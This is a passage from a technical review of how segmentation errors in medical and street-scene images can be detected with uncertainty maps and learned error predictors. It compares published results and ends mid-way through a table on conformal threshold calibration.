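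The formula alone doesn't justify this. Five networks trained on a dozen scans might all give nearly even class probabilities along an edge that they would have placed correctly if trained on a hundred. Their mean entropy would be high and their mutual information low, even though the cause was a lack of training data.

Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, tested whether each measure responds to its own kind of uncertainty and ignores the other. For aleatoric uncertainty, they correlated the uncertainty map with a map of where several annotators disagreed. For epistemic uncertainty, they checked whether an image-level score could pick out images unlike the training data. They used three kinds of data:

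- synthetic spheres and cubes, with blurred borders and three simulated annotators;
- CT crops of lung nodules outlined by four annotators, with nodules of an unfamiliar type as the shifted images;
- street scenes from a video game, with some labels randomly swapped and real photographs as the shifted images.

On the synthetic shapes, mean entropy, but not mutual information, captured the annotators' disagreement, as the theory predicts. On the lung nodules, mutual information often captured it too. Annotators disagree mostly at the edges of nodules, where networks' predictions also tend to differ. Kahl and colleagues concluded that the separation works in toy settings but can't be assumed to work on real data.

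The epistemic measures did pick out shifted images on all three kinds of data. Van Lente and colleagues later found the same with prostate MRI. A scan's average mutual information perfectly separated patients' scans from those of ten healthy volunteers, which were taken with a different MRI sequence. But the volunteers also differed in anatomy, and the researchers tested no other shift.

Two studies from 2026 still use the split, with opposite results. On the six heart test scans in *GRC-ProbNet*, the aleatoric map correlated with the true errors almost as well as total entropy did (0.510 against 0.521) and much better than the KL map (0.408). The paper suggests that the errors come mainly from ambiguity in the data. This is doubtful for networks fine-tuned on 13 scans, since more scans might well have removed some of the errors. Part of the gap could also come from the scale of the values,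 which affects this correlation.

In the four example regions that Biswas and colleagues show from the PET/CT study, the aleatoric map had low values even where the mask was wrong. Each network's predictions were confident, so the errors appeared as disagreement between the networks.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. The heart's chambers are present in every scan, so the networks mainly have to locate the walls, and all five can be similarly unsure where they run. With cancer lesions, the networks often have to decide whether a bright spot is a lesion at all, and some will mark it while others won't. If so, the split depends on the task as much as on whether more data would help.

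For an error map, how well a measure ranks errors matters more than what it is called. Total entropy is the safer default because it responds to both indecision and disagreement. Kahl and colleagues found something similar for whole images. On images like the training data, total uncertainty was consistently better than average at identifying poor masks, although epistemic measures did better on the lung scans and aleatoric ones on the street scenes.

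### Whether the extra runs are worth it

Maganti's comparison on 20 retinal photographs seems to strongly favour test-time augmentation. Six augmented runs gave an AUROC of 0.881 for finding wrong pixels, against 0.833 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.722 for 30 dropout runs. Flagging the most uncertain quarter of each image reduced the error rate among the remaining pixels from 6.4% to 1.3% with augmentation, and from 6.6% to 3.8% with dropout. The flagged quarter therefore contained about 85% of the errors with augmentation and about 57% with dropout.

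There are two reasons to doubt the size of this gap. First, the paper elsewhere gives an AUROC of 0.838 for 30 dropout runs, which would leave augmentation ahead by only 0.04. The Dice score also differs between the two places, so the results probably come from different trained networks. Second, Maganti measured uncertainty as variance for augmentation but as mutual information for dropout, so one can't tell how much of the advantage comes from augmentation itself. Kahl and colleagues warn against changing two things at once like this, and recommend varying each component of an uncertainty method separately.

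Maganti's comparison also omits the baseline that needs the least compute, the softmax entropy of a single run, which has an AUROC of 0.72 on the strip. Maganti instead assigns the single-run network an AUROC of 0.5, on the grounds that no meaningful uncertainty estimate exists without several runs.

Another of Maganti's results suggests that plain entropy might have done well. Multiplying the dropout map by $1 - 2|\bar p - 0.5|$ favours pixels whose mean probability is close to 0.5. Flagging 10.9% of the pixels this way caught about 54% of the errors, nearly as many as the unmodified map caught when 25% were flagged. A single run shows roughly how close each pixel's probability is to 0.5, so 30 runs may be unnecessary for much of the benefit.

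Kahl and colleagues found ensembles the most reliable across several uses, though test-time augmentation is often adequate and takes less compute. They tested failure detection on whole images, however, and question whether flagging individual pixels has a practical use. Radiotherapy planning is one plausible use. In the workflow that van Lente and colleagues studied, clinicians correct the outlines while the patient waits in position for treatment, so it could help to know where to look.

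Uncertainty maps can remain useful when the camera changes. When Maganti tested the retinal segmenter on two other collections of photographs without retraining, Dice fell from 0.79 to 0.73 but AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.84. Mild added noise and blur had a larger effect, lowering Dice from 0.76 to 0.52 and AUROC from 0.77 to 0.65.

### Scoring predicted objects

A pixel map can also be used to judge whole objects. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) did this for street scenes by estimating which segments of each mask were entirely false. A segment is a connected area with the same predicted class. They called the method meta-classification because it classifies the segmenter's classifications as true or false.

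For each segment they computed 15 numbers, including its size, its mean entropy and the mean gap between its two highest class probabilities. Uncertainty is usually high at the edge of a segment, so they also averaged it over the edge and the interior separately. A logistic regression then used these numbers and the segment's average class probabilities to estimate whether the segment overlapped any reference segment of the same class.

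The more accurate of their two segmenters produced 45,194 segments large enough to have an interior, and 11,331 of these had no such overlap. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.779 for mean entropy alone. At its default threshold, it detected about 60% of the false segments. Fitting the regression requires reference masks, which a plain uncertainty map does not need.

A missed object has no predicted segment of its own to score. On the strip, the predicted segments are pixels 1–3, 4–7 and 8–12. The missed object at pixels 10–11 lies inside the last one, which the segmenter labelled background. Since pixels 8, 9 and 12 are background, this segment overlaps the reference and counts as genuine. Its mean entropy is 0.19 bits, compared with 0.48 bits for the segment where the segmenter found an object. Similarly, a missed pedestrian might be part of a large segment labelled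 "road", most of which is road.

One could instead look for clusters of uncertain pixels within the predicted background and treat each cluster as a possible missed object. This works only if the uncertainty map shows raised uncertainty for at least some of the object's pixels, which it did not for the object on the strip.

### Bright contours and dark errors

In a two-class mask, the predicted contour is where the probability crosses 0.5, which is also where entropy peaks. Entropy is therefore high along correct contours as well as wrong ones, unless the probability jumps abruptly from near 0 to near 1.

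For example, if the probabilities of pixels 3–8 on the strip are shifted one place to the left, the mask covers pixels 3–6, which is exactly the first object. Pixels 2 and 6 now have the 0.97 bits of entropy that pixels 3 and 7 had before, but both are labelled correctly. The map looks the same except for its position, although both boundary errors are gone.

Averaging over runs doesn't remove the problem. Biswas and colleagues' maps showed high uncertainty along the edges of correctly outlined lesions. Van Lente and colleagues write that borders are always uncertain, and one of their examples is an accurate outline of the rectum with high uncertainty. Retinal vessels are especially difficult because they are so thin that much of each vessel is edge. The vessels cover 10–15% of a photograph, so the quarter of the image that Maganti flagged was about twice their total area.

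The opposite problem is a confident error, where the model is wrong but its uncertainty is low. If five ensemble members all give pixel 10 a probability of 0.03, their disagreement is zero, and adding more members that agree won't change that. Dropout may not help much, because it often changes the probability only slightly. Maganti gives the example of a background pixel whose probability ranges from 0.03 to 0.08 over 30 runs. The mutual information is then at most about 0.01 bits, whether or not the label is right.

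In the retinal photographs, the segmenter sometimes confidently mistook bright artefacts such as reflections for vessels. Neither dropout nor test-time augmentation caught these errors reliably. In one PET/CT example, four of the five networks marked the same false lesions, so the ensemble marked them too. Networks with the same architecture and training data are likely to misclassify the same look-alikes.

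It is less clear how common such errors are. Maganti gives no counts and is inconsistent about missed thin vessels, describing them in the discussion as confident errors with low uncertainty but reporting in the failure analysis that both methods raise the uncertainty there.

In the radiotherapy study, van Lente and colleagues tested their segmenter on 65 scans from ten patients. For each of the prostate, bladder and rectum, at least 70% of wrong pixels had an entropy above 0.10. They computed entropy for one class at a time, as $-p \log p$, and their reported values are consistent with natural logarithms. On that basis, an entropy below 0.10 means a probability above about 0.89 or below about 0.03, so up to roughly 30% of the wrong pixels may have been confident errors.

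### What the map can find without error labels

The same figures also show why uncertainty maps are useful. At least 97% of correct pixels had an entropy of 0.05 or less, so a threshold of 0.10 would catch at least 70% of the errors while flagging at most 3% of the correct pixels. But if 1% of all pixels are wrong, as many as four in five flagged pixels could still be correct.

van Lente and colleagues also divided the pixels into a certain and an uncertain group and compared their Dice scores. The certain group scored much higher, and the gap widened as they raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.36. The widening is weaker evidence than it looks. With their one-class entropy, a threshold above 0.347 selects only pixels whose probability for that class is below 0.5. Where only two classes compete, such a pixel never receives the class's label. The uncertain group then has no true positives,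 and its Dice score is zero however good the map is.

The PET/CT study shows that uncertainty can also be high at errors away from lesion boundaries. Biswas and colleagues examined 247 validation scans, 161 of them from patients with cancer. Median mutual information was higher for wrong voxels than for correct ones, and highest for false positives. In their examples, uncertainty was high throughout false and missed lesions, but mainly at the boundary of correct ones.

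Mutual information was also better at separating correctly marked lesion voxels from false positives than from false negatives. This comparison left out correctly labelled background. That stops easy background voxels from inflating the scores, but it also leaves out healthy tissue with high uncertainty, which would cause false alarms in a search for missed lesions.

They then gave the uncertainty map to a new set of networks as a third input, alongside the PET and CT images. On 321 held-out scans, the volume of missed lesions fell by about a third, but the volume of false lesions more than doubled and Dice barely changed (62.0% before, 61.7% after). The map may well have helped the new networks find lesions that the first ensemble missed, but the result doesn't prove it, because lowering the first ensemble's threshold for marking a lesion would also reduce missed lesions and increase false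 ones.

Softmax entropy is best suited to finding boundary errors, which are usually the majority. It also needs no labelled errors, so it can be used on a new segmenter, or on images from a new hospital, before anyone has drawn a reference mask. This makes it the natural baseline for dropout, ensembles and test-time augmentation, which are worth the extra runs only if they are better at finding the errors in the same mask.

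## Training a second network to predict the errors

An uncertainty map can't distinguish the missed object on the strip from plain background, because the segmenter gave both nearly the same low probability. The image might still distinguish them. If pixels 10 and 11 are visibly darker than their surroundings, a network with many similar misses in its training data could learn that a dark patch with a foreground probability of 0.03 is often an error. Such a network, called an *error predictor*, takes the image and the segmenter's output and returns a predicted error map.

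The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the segmenter on images that have reference masks but played no part in its training.
2. Compare each mask with its reference mask to get the true error map.
3. Train a second network to predict the true error map from the image, the mask and, where the segmenter provides them, the foreground probabilities.
4. On a new image, run the segmenter and then the error predictor. The mask itself doesn't change.

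### Why masks of the training images are too good

Reference masks are expensive, so most labelled images have usually gone into training the segmenter. Reusing them in step 1 is a problem because the segmenter has been trained to match their reference masks and makes far fewer errors on them than on new images. The remaining errors may also differ in kind from those on new images. Suppose a segmenter often misses pale lesions in new patients but has memorised the few in its training set. An error predictor trained on its masks for the training set would learn that the segmenter gets pale lesions right.

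Zhang and Chung introduced error-map networks for medical images in 2019. They had only 20 heart scans, so they added poor masks on purpose to get enough errors. Each scan had ten masks: the final outputs of a 3D network and its 2D version, plus four rough intermediate outputs from each. Over all the masks of the test scans, the predicted error map had a Dice overlap of 0.626 with the true error map. On the final 3D outputs, which are the masks someone would use, the overlap was only 0.431. Rough outputs have large errors that are easy to find, and training on them may also have taught the predictor to look for mistakes that a finished network rarely makes.

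Another option is to hold some labelled images back from the segmenter and train the error predictor on them. *FSNet* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier system that held back 20%. The segmenter then has less to learn from, and the error predictor gets only a fifth of the data.

Out-of-fold training avoids this trade-off by letting both networks learn from every labelled image. Paul and colleagues used it on 1,686 photographs of skin lesions from ISIC 2018, a public collection. They divided the images into five parts, or folds, trained a segmenter on four of them and ran it on the fifth. They repeated this for each fold, so that every image had a mask from a segmenter that had not trained on it. They pooled these masks to train one error predictor, and then trained a final segmenter on all 1,686 images using the same training procedure.

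A few details decide whether the errors are really honest:

- Each fold's segmenter trains for a fixed number of passes through the data. Stopping at the moment when it does best on the held-out fold would make those masks too good again.
- Near-duplicate images belong in the same fold, and so do several scans of one patient.
- The error predictor learns from five segmenters but works with a sixth. Its inputs must therefore mean the same thing for all six, which is true of the image, the probabilities, the mask and the distance to the predicted contour. It isn't true of internal features, because a channel that responds to hair in one network may respond to something else in another.

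Each fold's segmenter was trained on only 80% of the images, so the final segmenter should make slightly fewer errors than the segmenters whose errors the predictor learned from. The predictor will therefore tend to predict slightly too many errors. The whole procedure takes six segmenter runs of about 34 minutes each and one predictor run of 41 minutes, or roughly four hours on one data-centre GPU.

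### A loss for rare errors

Let $r_i$ be the predicted probability that pixel $i$ is wrong, and $e_i$ the true error map. The standard loss is the cross-entropy, which for an image of $N$ pixels is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[e_i \log r_i + (1-e_i)\log(1-r_i)\big].$$

Paul and colleagues average this loss over images. It is lowest when $r_i$ equals the actual frequency of errors among pixels that the network can't tell apart. One can then treat the $r_i$ values as probabilities and add them up to estimate how many pixels in a mask are wrong.

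Because errors are rare, accuracy is a misleading measure of a predicted error map. On ISIC 2018, only 3.2% of pixels were wrong, so a map that predicted no errors would be correct for about 96.8% of pixels. On the final 3D outputs, Zhang and Chung's predicted error map was correct for 97.6% of voxels, less than the 98.2% that an empty map would have scored. Yet the segmentation was wrong at 38% of the voxels their map flagged, compared with 1.8% of all voxels, so a flagged voxel was about 20 times as likely to be wrong as one chosen at random.

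A common response is to give wrong pixels more weight by multiplying the first term of the loss by some $w > 1$. FSNet does this. For pixels whose true chance of being wrong is $\pi$, the output that minimises the weighted loss is no longer $\pi$ but

$$r^* = \frac{w\pi}{w\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

If 3.2% of pixels are wrong, giving them a weight of 30 roughly balances them against the 96.8% that are correct. A pixel with a 3.2% chance of error then gets a value of 0.50, one with a 10% chance gets 0.77, and one with a 0.5% chance gets 0.13. Adding up these values would overestimate the number of errors many times over.

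This damage can be reversed if $w$ is known, because solving the formula for $\pi$ gives $\pi = r^*/(r^* + w(1-r^*))$. The formula also preserves the order of the pixels, so scores that depend only on ranking, such as AUPRC, would not change for a network that minimised its loss perfectly. Real networks don't minimise it perfectly, so the weight may still help or hurt the ranking. Losses based on overlap, such as the Dice loss that Zhang and Chung added to cross-entropy, have no simple correction because they push the outputs towards 0 or 1.

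Paul and colleagues used no weights because they wanted to add up the probabilities. Their best ISIC map had a Brier score of 0.0223. A map with the value 0.032 everywhere would score about 0.031, so the predictor's score was a little over a quarter lower. Without weights, most values are far below 0.5. A pixel at 0.2 is six times as likely to be wrong as the average pixel, so a cut-off of 0.5 would miss many errors that the map ranks highly.

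### Designs from 2019 to 2021

The older designs differ in what the error predictor receives and in what it learns to output:

| Design | Inputs | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Separate error-map network | image and mask | right or wrong |
| Shared features | the segmenter's internal features, sometimes with the image and class scores | right or wrong |
| True-class probability | the segmenter's internal features | the probability that the segmenter gave to the correct class |
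| Re-synthesis | image, mask, and an image generated from the mask | right or wrong |

**A separate error-map network** is a second segmentation model whose two classes are "right" and "wrong". Zhang and Chung reused the architecture of their segmenter. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2020) objected in *Collaborative Boundary-aware Context Encoding Networks for Error Map Prediction* that raw image intensities and finished labels are too different to stack together as one input. Their AEP-Net has one branch for the mask and another for the image. The image branch also learns to draw the boundaries between classes, where errors are most likely. A further part estimates the overall share of wrong voxels. On brain scans, AEP-Net's error maps had a Dice overlap of 0.836 with the true errors, compared with 0.782 for a plain network of similar size.

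That average overstates the method's performance, because many of the masks came from half-trained networks. For masks with a Dice score between 0.6 and 0.7, AEP-Net's error map had an overlap of 0.907 with the true errors. For masks between 0.9 and 0.95, which are like those a good segmenter produces, the overlap was 0.638. Most of the fall was in precision, which dropped from 0.89 to 0.53, while recall dropped from 0.93 to 0.80. When a mask has few errors, even a few false alarms make up a large share of what the map flags.

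**Sharing the segmenter's features** saves computation, and the features may hold signs of failure that the final probabilities no longer show. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) uses the same architecture for the error predictor and the segmenter, and the two share an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. On driving scenes, the predictor beat two uncertainty methods by 3.2% and 6.7% in a precision-recall analysis. Combining it with an uncertainty method gave a further gain of up to 3.7%, so the two kinds of map were not redundant.

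FSNet trains the segmenter and the error predictor together. Its predictor receives the segmenter's features as well as the image, the class scores, the entropy and the predicted labels. Rahman and colleagues first train the segmenter alone until it stops improving, then train both networks on the sum of their losses. They use the whole training set for this, so the predictor learns from masks of images that the segmenter was also trained on.

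**Regressing the true-class probability** replaces the labels "right" and "wrong" with a graded target, the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. A classifier's highest class probability can't reveal confident errors, so *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) uses the true-class probability, which is much more informative. On the strip, it is 0.03 at both pixels of the missed object, 0.40 at the two edge errors and at least 0.90 everywhere else. With $K$ classes, a value above 1/2 guarantees that the predicted label is right, and a value below $1/K$ guarantees that it is wrong. With two classes, both bounds are 1/2, so the true-class probability separates right from wrong perfectly.

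Computing it requires the reference mask, of course, so Corbière and colleagues train a small network called ConfidNet to estimate it from the segmenter's features. ConfidNet minimises the squared difference between its output and the true-class probability, and here the perfect separation is lost. Suppose the segmenter gave its chosen label a probability $c$, and that label has a chance $q$ of being wrong. In the two-class case, the best estimate under squared loss is the average true-class probability, and one minus that average is

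$$(1-c) + q\,(2c-1).$$

A pixel with low confidence ($c = 0.55$) and a 10% chance of error gets a failure score of 0.46, while a pixel with high confidence ($c = 0.97$) and a 40% chance of error gets 0.41. The score still reflects the segmenter's own uncertainty, so it can rank a pixel that is more likely to be wrong below one that is less likely to be. A network trained on plain error labels would output the chance of error, $q$, and rank the two pixels correctly.

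**Re-synthesis** looks for errors by generating an image from the predicted mask and comparing it with the original photograph. *Synthesize then Compare* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator to turn a mask into a realistic image. If the segmenter labels a person as a pole, the generator draws a pole there, and the result no longer resembles the photograph. A second network then takes the photograph, the generated image and the mask, and predicts the error map. This comparison has to be learned because the generator may give a correctly labelled car a different colour, and subtracting one image from the other would highlight that difference too.

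This method, SynthCP, doesn't use the segmenter's probabilities. On the strip, the generator would produce background at pixels 10 and 11 however confident the segmenter was, so any visible object there would differ from the generated image. An outline that is one pixel off would barely change the generated image, so the method seems better suited to finding missed or misclassified objects than boundary errors.

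Rahman and colleagues compared all these approaches on street scenes. They used two segmenters, FCN8 and DeepLabV2, and trained everything on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The table gives AUPRC for wrong pixels in percent, with FCN8 before the slash and DeepLabV2 after it:

| Method | Cityscapes | BDD100k (new images) | Mapillary (new images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 50.3 / 48.5 | 60.4 / 54.7 | 58.3 / 48.0 |
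| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.2 / 47.9 | 59.8 / 38.3 | 57.3 / 47.4 |
| True-class probability | 48.5 / 45.6 | 58.0 / 47.9 | 56.2 / 33.0 |
| Separate error-map network | 52.2 / 48.8 | 61.8 / 53.2 | 55.5 / 43.8 |
| SynthCP | 55.5 / 50.0 | 62.8 / 53.6 | 58.6 / 49.5 |
| FSNet | 67.8 / 57.8 | 72.3 / 71.8 | 68.3 / 63.2 |

The highest class probability takes no extra computation, yet it beat the true-class probability in all six comparisons and the separate error-map network in three of the four comparisons on new image collections. SynthCP uses the same backbone and training as that network, so the gap of 0.4 to 5.7 points between them measures how much the generated image adds.

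FSNet's lead is much larger, but its masks came from its own jointly trained segmenter, and AUPRC rises when a segmenter makes more errors. The Cityscapes results hint at this effect. With correct pixels as the positives, FSNet scored slightly below SynthCP with FCN8 (98.98 against 99.18), as it would if its segmenter made more errors. Its AUROC was higher, though, at 94.4 against 92.9, so part of the lead is probably real. The segmenters were also weak, with mean IoUs of about 30% and 33%. They presumably made plenty of errors on their training images too, which would explain why FSNet could learn from those errors. A stronger segmenter may make too few training errors for this to work.

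### A comparison on identical masks

Paul and colleagues' comparison doesn't have this problem, because every score in it ranks the pixels of the same masks. They used the ISIC skin photographs and a set of breast ultrasound images called BUSI. The learned predictors all used out-of-fold training. Non-boundary recall is the share of non-boundary error pixels in the top-ranked 10% of each image:

| Error score | ISIC: AUPRC | ISIC: non-boundary recall | BUSI: AUPRC | BUSI: non-boundary recall |
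|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.318 | 0.214 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Test-time augmentation, 8 views | 0.336 | 0.236 | 0.291 | 0.169 |
| Disagreement of 5 networks | 0.352 | 0.268 | 0.309 | 0.204 |
| Local error predictor | 0.394 | 0.331 | 0.341 | 0.248 |
| Local, with contour distance | 0.405 | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.262 |
| Multiscale, true-class probability | 0.421 | 0.429 | 0.379 | 0.347 |
| Multiscale error predictor | 0.449 | 0.512 | 0.423 | 0.437 |
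| Multiscale, with contour distance | 0.458 | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.429 |

Every learned predictor did better than every uncertainty map. The advantage was largest for non-boundary errors, where recall more than doubled on both datasets. Excluding errors within two pixels of the reference contour, many of which may be due to how the annotator drew it, also widened the advantage. With those errors excluded, the best predictor's AUPRC on ISIC was 0.324, compared with 0.192 for entropy.

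The local predictors use the image, the probabilities and the mask, but only within a window of 5 by 5 pixels. In a window that small, the middle of a missed lesion may look like ordinary skin. A multiscale network uses the whole image, so it can detect that the patch is darker than the skin around it. On ISIC, non-boundary recall rose by 0.117 from entropy to the local predictor, and by another 0.181 from the local predictor to the multiscale network. On BUSI, the gains were 0.096 and 0.189, so the second step accounted for most of the improvement on both datasets.

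Wide context therefore gives most of the gain in finding non-boundary errors. For AUPRC on ISIC, however, the local predictor provides more than half of the improvement (0.076 of 0.140), presumably because most errors lie at boundaries, where a small window is enough. The multiscale network has about 200 times as many parameters as the local ones (1.94 million compared with roughly 10,000). Paul and colleagues did not test a large network with a small window, so some of the gain may come from size rather than context.

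In the table, adding the distance to the predicted contour improved the local predictor slightly on both datasets, but it improved the multiscale network only on ISIC. The multiscale network probably did not benefit on BUSI because most non-boundary errors there are missed lesions and false detections, and the position of the predicted contour gives little information about either. Adding another hand-made input, the agreement between edges in the image and in the probability map, worked no better than a control network with the same number of parameters.

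The regressor for the true-class probability had the same multiscale architecture as the predictor trained on error labels, but it found fewer non-boundary errors (0.429 against 0.512 on ISIC). This would be expected if it ranks pixels where the segmentation model is uncertain above pixels where the model is confident but probably wrong.

Another approach is to train the segmenter so that its own entropy matches its errors. Paul and colleagues tried this with a published loss, Boundary-Guided US-Loss, which raised the AUPRC of entropy to 0.361 on ISIC and 0.318 on BUSI. A separate error predictor, retrained for the new segmenter, did better on the same masks, reaching 0.452 and 0.426.

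The predictor is also faster. With the distance calculation, it takes 3.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 19.7 for the five networks and 31.4 for test-time augmentation. So once someone has labelled the images and trained the networks, there is little reason to prefer an uncertainty map for a segmenter that stays the same. But even the best map, with 10% of each image flagged, missed nearly half of the non-boundary error pixels on ISIC and 57% on BUSI.

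### Predicting the errors of a black-box segmenter

Some segmenters return only a mask, with no probabilities or features. *MISeg-Agent* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this case with 1,194 CT scans from seven public datasets, 1,074 for training and 120 for testing. The targets are the main part of the aorta and organs such as the liver, pancreas and spleen, together with their tumours in some datasets.

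An and colleagues took masks from three pretrained segmenters and trained a separate error predictor for each segmenter. The predictor is a 3D network that receives the scan at two contrast settings, the mask, and each voxel's distance to the surface of the mask. It doesn't receive the name of the segmenter or the organ. It can therefore identify the target only from the mask, and an empty mask would give it no information about which organ is missing.

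For each voxel, the network outputs an error score $e$ and a score $\beta$ for the kind of error. The false-negative score is $e\beta$ and the false-positive score is $e(1-\beta)$. An and colleagues acknowledge that the mask already determines the kind of error, so their system later keeps only false-negative candidates outside the mask and false-positive candidates inside it.

They tested every predictor on the 120 test scans with masks from all three segmenters, and computed the Dice overlap between predicted and true errors, averaged over false negatives and false positives:

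| Source of the training masks | Dice of that source's masks | Error Dice on masks from all three sources |
|---|---|---|
| NV-Segment-CTMR | 0.915 | 0.56 |
| TotalSegmentator | 0.829 | 0.55 |
| SegVol | 0.769 | 0.65 |

The predictor trained on the worst masks did best, possibly because poor masks contain more numerous and varied errors to learn from. Missing tissue was harder to find than excess tissue. For the predictor trained on NV-Segment-CTMR masks, the error Dice was 0.44 for false negatives and 0.68 for false positives. Missing tissue could be anywhere outside the mask, which is a much larger region to search than the mask itself.

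It is less clear how well these predictors transfer to segmenters they weren't trained on. A third of the test masks came from the source each predictor was trained on, and An and colleagues report only the pooled result. SegVol's masks have the largest errors, which are usually the easiest to find, so the predictor trained on them may owe its lead to its results on those masks. Some transfer must have occurred, because if every mask counts equally, a predictor with a pooled score of 0.55 must have averaged at least 0.33 on the other two sources, even with a perfect score on its own. Measuring how much would require separate results for all nine pairs of training and test source. An and colleagues use "model-agnostic" only to mean that the predictor needs no access to the segmenter's internals, not that it will work for any segmenter.

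Some of the training masks may also contain too few errors. The segmenters came pretrained, and any that had been trained on some of these public scans would make unusually few errors on them. An and colleagues found that the predictors became less reliable as the masks improved, as in the older heart and brain studies.

### Errors that both networks miss

An error predictor usually learns from the same images and reference masks as the segmenter, and often has a similar architecture. If an object is too faint or unusual for the segmenter, it may be too faint or unusual for the error predictor as well.

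Two of Paul and colleagues' examples show this. In one, the segmenter confidently marked a compact false lesion far from the real one, and the error predictor gave high values to its border but low values to its interior. In the other, the segmenter missed a small lesion entirely, and the predictor responded only weakly there. The thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports the same problem for ConfidNet on photographs of house numbers. In one example, the classifier assigned a probability of 0.93 to the wrong digit. ConfidNet lowered the confidence to 0.74, which is better but still too high to give much warning of the error.

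Any threshold low enough to catch these errors would also flag much of the image, because they rank below many correct pixels. Evidence that doesn't depend on the segmenter's confidence could help, such as SynthCP's comparison with a generated image, but the modest gains in street scenes suggest that it isn't a full solution.

### When the segmenter or the images change

After the segmenter is updated, an error predictor continues to predict the old version's mistakes until someone retrains it. An uncertainty map doesn't have this problem because the current segmenter produces it.

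Paul and colleagues tested an error predictor trained for a U-Net on a more accurate segmenter, DeepLabV3+. They reset the warning thresholds to keep the average fraction of missed errors at or near the same 20% target, separately for boundary and non-boundary errors. With a predictor trained on DeepLabV3+'s own errors, the warnings covered 10.3% of the image on ISIC and 17.4% on BUSI. With the U-Net's predictor, they covered 12.6% and 19.9%. The U-Net's predictor still worked, but reviewers would have had to check about a fifth more area on ISIC and a seventh more on BUSI. Both segmenters were convolutional networks trained on the same images, so the increase could be larger after a switch to a very different model.

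An error predictor can do worse on images from a new source even if the segmenter stays the same. Paul and colleagues ran their ISIC networks on PH², a collection of skin photographs from another source. With the top-ranked 10% of each image flagged, the average share of non-boundary errors missed rose from 35% to 43%. In the street-scene comparison, the separate error-map network beat the highest class probability on Cityscapes but lost to it on Mapillary, with both segmenters. It is therefore worth comparing a predictor with plain entropy on a few labelled images from each new site, since entropy needs no second network and may work better there.

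### Underestimating the worst masks

Paul and colleagues call the forecast number of wrong pixels in an image, $\sum_i r_i$, its predicted error load. The rank correlation between this load and the true count was 0.74 on ISIC and 0.61 on BUSI. Zhang and Chung found a much higher correlation, 0.972, between predicted and true pixel accuracy, but their test masks included the rough intermediate outputs, some with Dice scores below 0.3, and a high correlation is easier to reach when some masks are obviously very bad.

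The error predictor was least accurate on the worst-segmented images. Among the tenth of images with the most errors, the median ratio of predicted to actual wrong pixels was 0.58 on ISIC and 0.44 on BUSI. A typical image in the BUSI group therefore had more than twice as many wrong pixels as its error map predicted. Much of this underestimate comes from confidently missed lesions and false detections, because the predictor gives low values to many of their pixels.

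Some of this shortfall would appear even with a perfectly calibrated predictor. Suppose the predictor expects 1,000 errors in each of two images, but one has 500 and the other has 1,500. Selecting the images with the most errors would pick the second, whose ratio of predicted to actual errors is 0.67, even though the predictions were right on average. Testing calibration would require grouping the images by predicted number of errors instead and comparing the predicted and actual totals within each group.

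The cause makes little difference to someone using the map. A low total doesn't rule out a badly wrong mask, and the map also covers large failures least well. With 10% of each image flagged, the map caught 65% of the non-boundary errors in the average affected ISIC image, but the recall in the table above is only 0.526. The lower figure is presumably calculated from the pixels of all images pooled, which gives more weight to images with large missed regions.

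## Setting warning thresholds and giving the map to a reviewer

A predicted error map gives every pixel a number, but a reviewer needs to know which pixels to check, so someone has to turn the map into a set of warnings. Marking a smaller area saves the reviewer time but leaves more errors outside it.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed share of the image

A fixed threshold applies the same cutoff to every image, and each pixel whose value exceeds it gets a warning. If the values are calibrated error probabilities, a threshold of 0.2 means that every pixel with a warning has more than a one in five chance of being wrong. The reviewer's workload varies, because an easy image may get hardly any warnings and a difficult one may get many.

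A warning threshold can flag a fixed share of each image, such as the highest-ranked 10% of pixels. This makes the reviewer's workload predictable, but the reviewer has to check 10% of the pixels even when the mask is flawless. And if 30% of an image's pixels are wrong, the warnings can cover at most a third of them.

Maganti compared the two rules on the retinal photographs, after tuning both on four validation images. The shares of errors caught below follow from the error rates that Maganti reports before and after removing the flagged pixels:

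| Uncertainty map | Rule | Share of pixels flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | fixed threshold | 33.4% | about 51% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | fixed share | 25.0% | about 57% |
| Test-time augmentation | fixed threshold | 13.2% | about 61% |
| Test-time augmentation | fixed share | 25.0% | about 85% |

Maganti concludes that the decision rule matters more than the choice of uncertainty map. The dropout rows are better evidence for this than the augmentation rows, because the fixed share caught more errors there while flagging fewer pixels. This suggests that the same dropout value meant different things in different photographs. In the augmentation rows, the fixed share also caught more errors, but it flagged nearly twice as many pixels, so those rows don't support the conclusion.

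With a learned error map, it may matter less whether you use a fixed threshold or flag a fixed share of each image. On the ISIC skin photographs, a fixed threshold that Paul and colleagues used flagged 9.8% of the average image and missed 18.1% of its errors. Flagging exactly 10% of every image missed 17.4%.

Those shares of missed errors could be measured only because the test images had reference masks. A reviewer can't tell from either rule alone what share of the errors to expect outside the warnings.

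### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses the threshold to meet a target for the missed-error fraction. It needs $n$ calibration images that have reference masks and that neither the segmenter nor the error predictor trained on. For each candidate threshold, one computes the missed-error fraction $L_j$ of every calibration image $j$. Lowering the threshold only adds warnings, so no $L_j$ can rise. The rule is to choose the smallest warned area for which

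$$\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n + 1}{n+1} \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the target. If no threshold satisfies this, the rule warns the whole image. An image without errors has no missed-error fraction, so it doesn't count towards $n$.

With a target of 0.20 and 49 calibration images, the sum plus one may be at most $0.20 \times 50 = 10$. The missed-error fractions may therefore add up to 9, an average of 0.184. With only four images, they must all be zero. Larger calibration sets bring the permitted average closer to the target:

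| Calibration images with errors | Largest permitted sum | Largest permitted average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
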